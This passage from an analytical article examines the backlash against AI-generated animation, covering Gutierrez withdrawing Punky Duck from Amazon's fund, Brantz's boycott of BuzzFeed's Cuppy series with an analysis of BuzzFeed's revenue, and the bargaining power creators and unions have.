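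Kotaku reported that Gutierrez backed away after a day of "subtweets" (posts that criticise someone without naming them) by the director Guillermo del Toro. Del Toro had produced *The Book of Life*, the film that established Gutierrez as a director, so his disapproval would have been harder to dismiss than a stranger's. Bleeding Cool reported that Gutierrez also received threats.

He withdrew on Friday 29 May, two days after Amazon's announcement. In a statement carried by Cartoon Brew, he said he was leaving the programme and "will not be making a Punky Duck series". He said he had meant to show artists "driving this new tech", apologised to the people he had upset and promised to do better. He didn't say that he now thought AI animation was wrong or that Amazon had misled him. The protest clearly led him to withdraw, but it may not have changed his mind about the technology.

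TheWrap's *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash* reports that Gutierrez left the GenAI Creators' Fund altogether. Bleeding Cool says he cancelled the series, which he could do only if he had kept the rights or Amazon agreed. If Amazon had bought the rights, it could in theory hire another director, just as BuzzFeed can make a Cuppy series without Brantz. That would be a strange choice, since Gutierrez's reputation was much of the reason to announce the project.

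*Punky Duck* was also the least objectionable project by one of Brantz's own standards, since its creator had consented. It was dropped within two days, while BuzzFeed kept a series that Cuppy's creator had publicly condemned. This is most likely because Gutierrez depended on other artists' goodwill and was easy to reach. Protesters who cared mainly about consent got the wrong result, but those who opposed all AI animation got part of what they wanted.

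### The boycott

Brantz's statement drew much sympathetic coverage. Gizmodo treated it as part of a wider revolt in the animation industry against Amazon's fund, and quoted her saying she felt "like my intestines were pulled out of my body". The animation news account ToonHive shared her call for a boycott on X.

But Brantz's own post reached relatively few people. Graphika recorded 52,400 views on Instagram, where Cuppy had more than 3 million followers, according to Clownfish TV. The view count may have risen later, and it leaves out people who read her words elsewhere. Still, she was at a disadvantage compared with Kupetsky, who spoke to her audience through the show's accounts until BuzzFeed apparently intervened. BuzzFeed presumably controls Cuppy's accounts, so Brantz couldn't use them to tell Cuppy's fans what she thought of the series.

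The decline in BuzzFeed's revenue grew from 12 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 22 per cent in the second, which included the first five weeks of the boycott. The timing alone could suggest that the boycott hurt BuzzFeed. The figures the company published in August show where the change came from. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Revenue compared with a year earlier | January to March | April to June |
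|---|---|---|
| Advertising | down 20% | down 23% |
| Commerce and other | down 32% | down 31% |
| Content | up 69% | down 7% |
| Total | down 12% | down 22% |

Revenue from advertising and commerce, where a reader boycott would show up first, was shrinking at nearly the same rate before Brantz spoke out. Most of the difference between the quarters came from content, which covers sponsored posts, films, licensing and television projects. Content revenue depends heavily on a limited number of deals, and the first quarter of 2026 looked good partly because the same quarter of 2025 was so weak.

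The time people spent with BuzzFeed's content also fell by about 7.5 million hours from a year earlier, or about 11 per cent, to 62.3 million hours. Even if each of the 52,400 views of Brantz's post came from a different person, every viewer would have had to spend over four fewer hours a day on BuzzFeed until the end of June to cause that drop.

A smaller boycott could have happened without showing up in these numbers. BuzzFeed's measure of time spent excludes Instagram, TikTok and Facebook, where many of Cuppy's fans would have seen her. The commerce figure includes income from licensed products but consists mostly of commission on shopping links, so a fall in sales of Cuppy merchandise would not be visible.

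BuzzFeed's finances got much worse in the autumn. It reported a net loss of $18.7 million for the third quarter, and on 5 November its shares fell to $0.50, compared with the $3.00 Allen's firm had paid in May. The A.V. Club's *Embracing AI didn't do BuzzFeed's financials any favors* says the company's enthusiasm for AI "has backfired". BuzzFeed had been warning of insolvency before Amazon announced the Cuppy series, though AI may have made things worse. The article offers no evidence that readers or advertisers left because of AI, and it doesn't mention Brantz's boycott.

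The boycott of the series is harder to judge. Viewers can't refuse to watch something before it comes out, and Prime Video sells a subscription to its whole catalogue, so Amazon might not notice a few thousand people avoiding one cartoon. Cancelled subscriptions would get more attention, particularly if people gave the series as their reason.

### Who could say no

Clownfish TV treats the Chikn Nuggit reversal as a precedent, arguing that public pressure is the only tool creators have and that it can work. But Brantz had less to withhold than Kupetsky or Gutierrez. Kupetsky could stop supplying a voice and new episodes that BuzzFeed needed every week. Gutierrez could take his name and his own work off a series that had little identity without him. Brantz could withhold only her approval, because BuzzFeed already had years of Cuppy drawings, videos and scripts, and had apparently begun planning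 the series before it spoke to her.

BuzzFeed also had more to lose this time. In March it could remove one character from an unannounced project and perhaps continue with others. Removing Cuppy from *Cupcake & Friends* would end a series that Amazon had already ordered and announced. BuzzFeed presumably has a contract with Amazon, and might have to repay money or compensate it for withdrawing. Gutierrez probably had an agreement with Amazon too and still left, but a studio gains little by forcing an unwilling director to make a cartoon. Neither contract is public, so it is possible that BuzzFeed could have withdrawn easily and didn't want to.

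The people best placed to stop the Cuppy series were therefore the ones BuzzFeed and Amazon needed to make it. Kupetsky, who had voiced Cuppy, may have been one of them, and in March she called herself "very anti-AI". BuzzFeed might have needed her help if it wanted Cuppy to sound the same, though it could have hired somebody new. It is not known whether BuzzFeed asked her.

Refusing work is a lot to ask of animators at the moment. When BuzzFeed gave way over Chikn, Kupetsky said in a post quoted by Comics Beat that she was happy to have the crew "safe and employed" when animation jobs were so scarce. Katz (2026) reported the company's job cuts on 27 July in *BuzzFeed to Lay Off 35% of Workforce After Byron Allen Takeover*, and The A.V. Club puts the number at 180 people. It is unclear whether the animation team was among them, but a threat to resign carries less weight with an employer already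 cutting a third of its staff, unless the person making the threat has made a hit.

A union could spread that risk. Clownfish TV cites internal surveys by the Animation Guild, Hollywood's animation union. In these surveys, 87 per cent of respondents wanted to bar employers from training AI on unionised work, and all supported a contract clause to stop AI from displacing members. The unanimous result suggests that the surveys mainly reached people who already felt strongly, but the guild would have support if it fought for these terms. The terms would help animators on a future Cuppy series more than Brantz, because a contract covering current staff wouldn't normally give a former employee control over a character.

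### The series since May

It is unclear whether *Cupcake & Friends* had been finished, delayed or abandoned by early December 2026. BuzzFeed defended the project in its reply to Brantz, and there has been no confirmed change of plan by BuzzFeed or Amazon since then. If production kept to the five weeks Amazon had allowed for a pilot, one should have existed by early July, but that doesn't mean the series was finished.

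BuzzFeed didn't mention the series in its August results, which is a little surprising because an order from Amazon would seem to be good news for a company trying to reassure investors about its future in AI and streaming. The project could have stalled, but it could equally be that the deal was too small to matter to investors, that Amazon controlled the publicity, or that BuzzFeed didn't want to revive the argument.

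Allen has meanwhile concentrated on free streaming. *Byron Allen's BuzzFeed to Launch First Branded Free, Ad-Supported Streaming Service* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that BuzzFeed TV is due to launch on 11 December with 765 channels, as well as films and shows on demand. BuzzFeed could show the old Cuppy videos there. That wouldn't require AI, but it might still break the promise Brantz describes if BuzzFeed didn't ask her first.

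Brantz's own next step is just as uncertain. She was considering legal action in May, and it is unclear whether she has taken any.

Prime Video has since released *Castle Walls*, an AI-made series from another producer, so Amazon hasn't given up on this kind of programme. If *Cupcake & Friends* never appears, the reason is more likely to be BuzzFeed, the quality of the show or the dispute over Cuppy than a general retreat from AI by Amazon.
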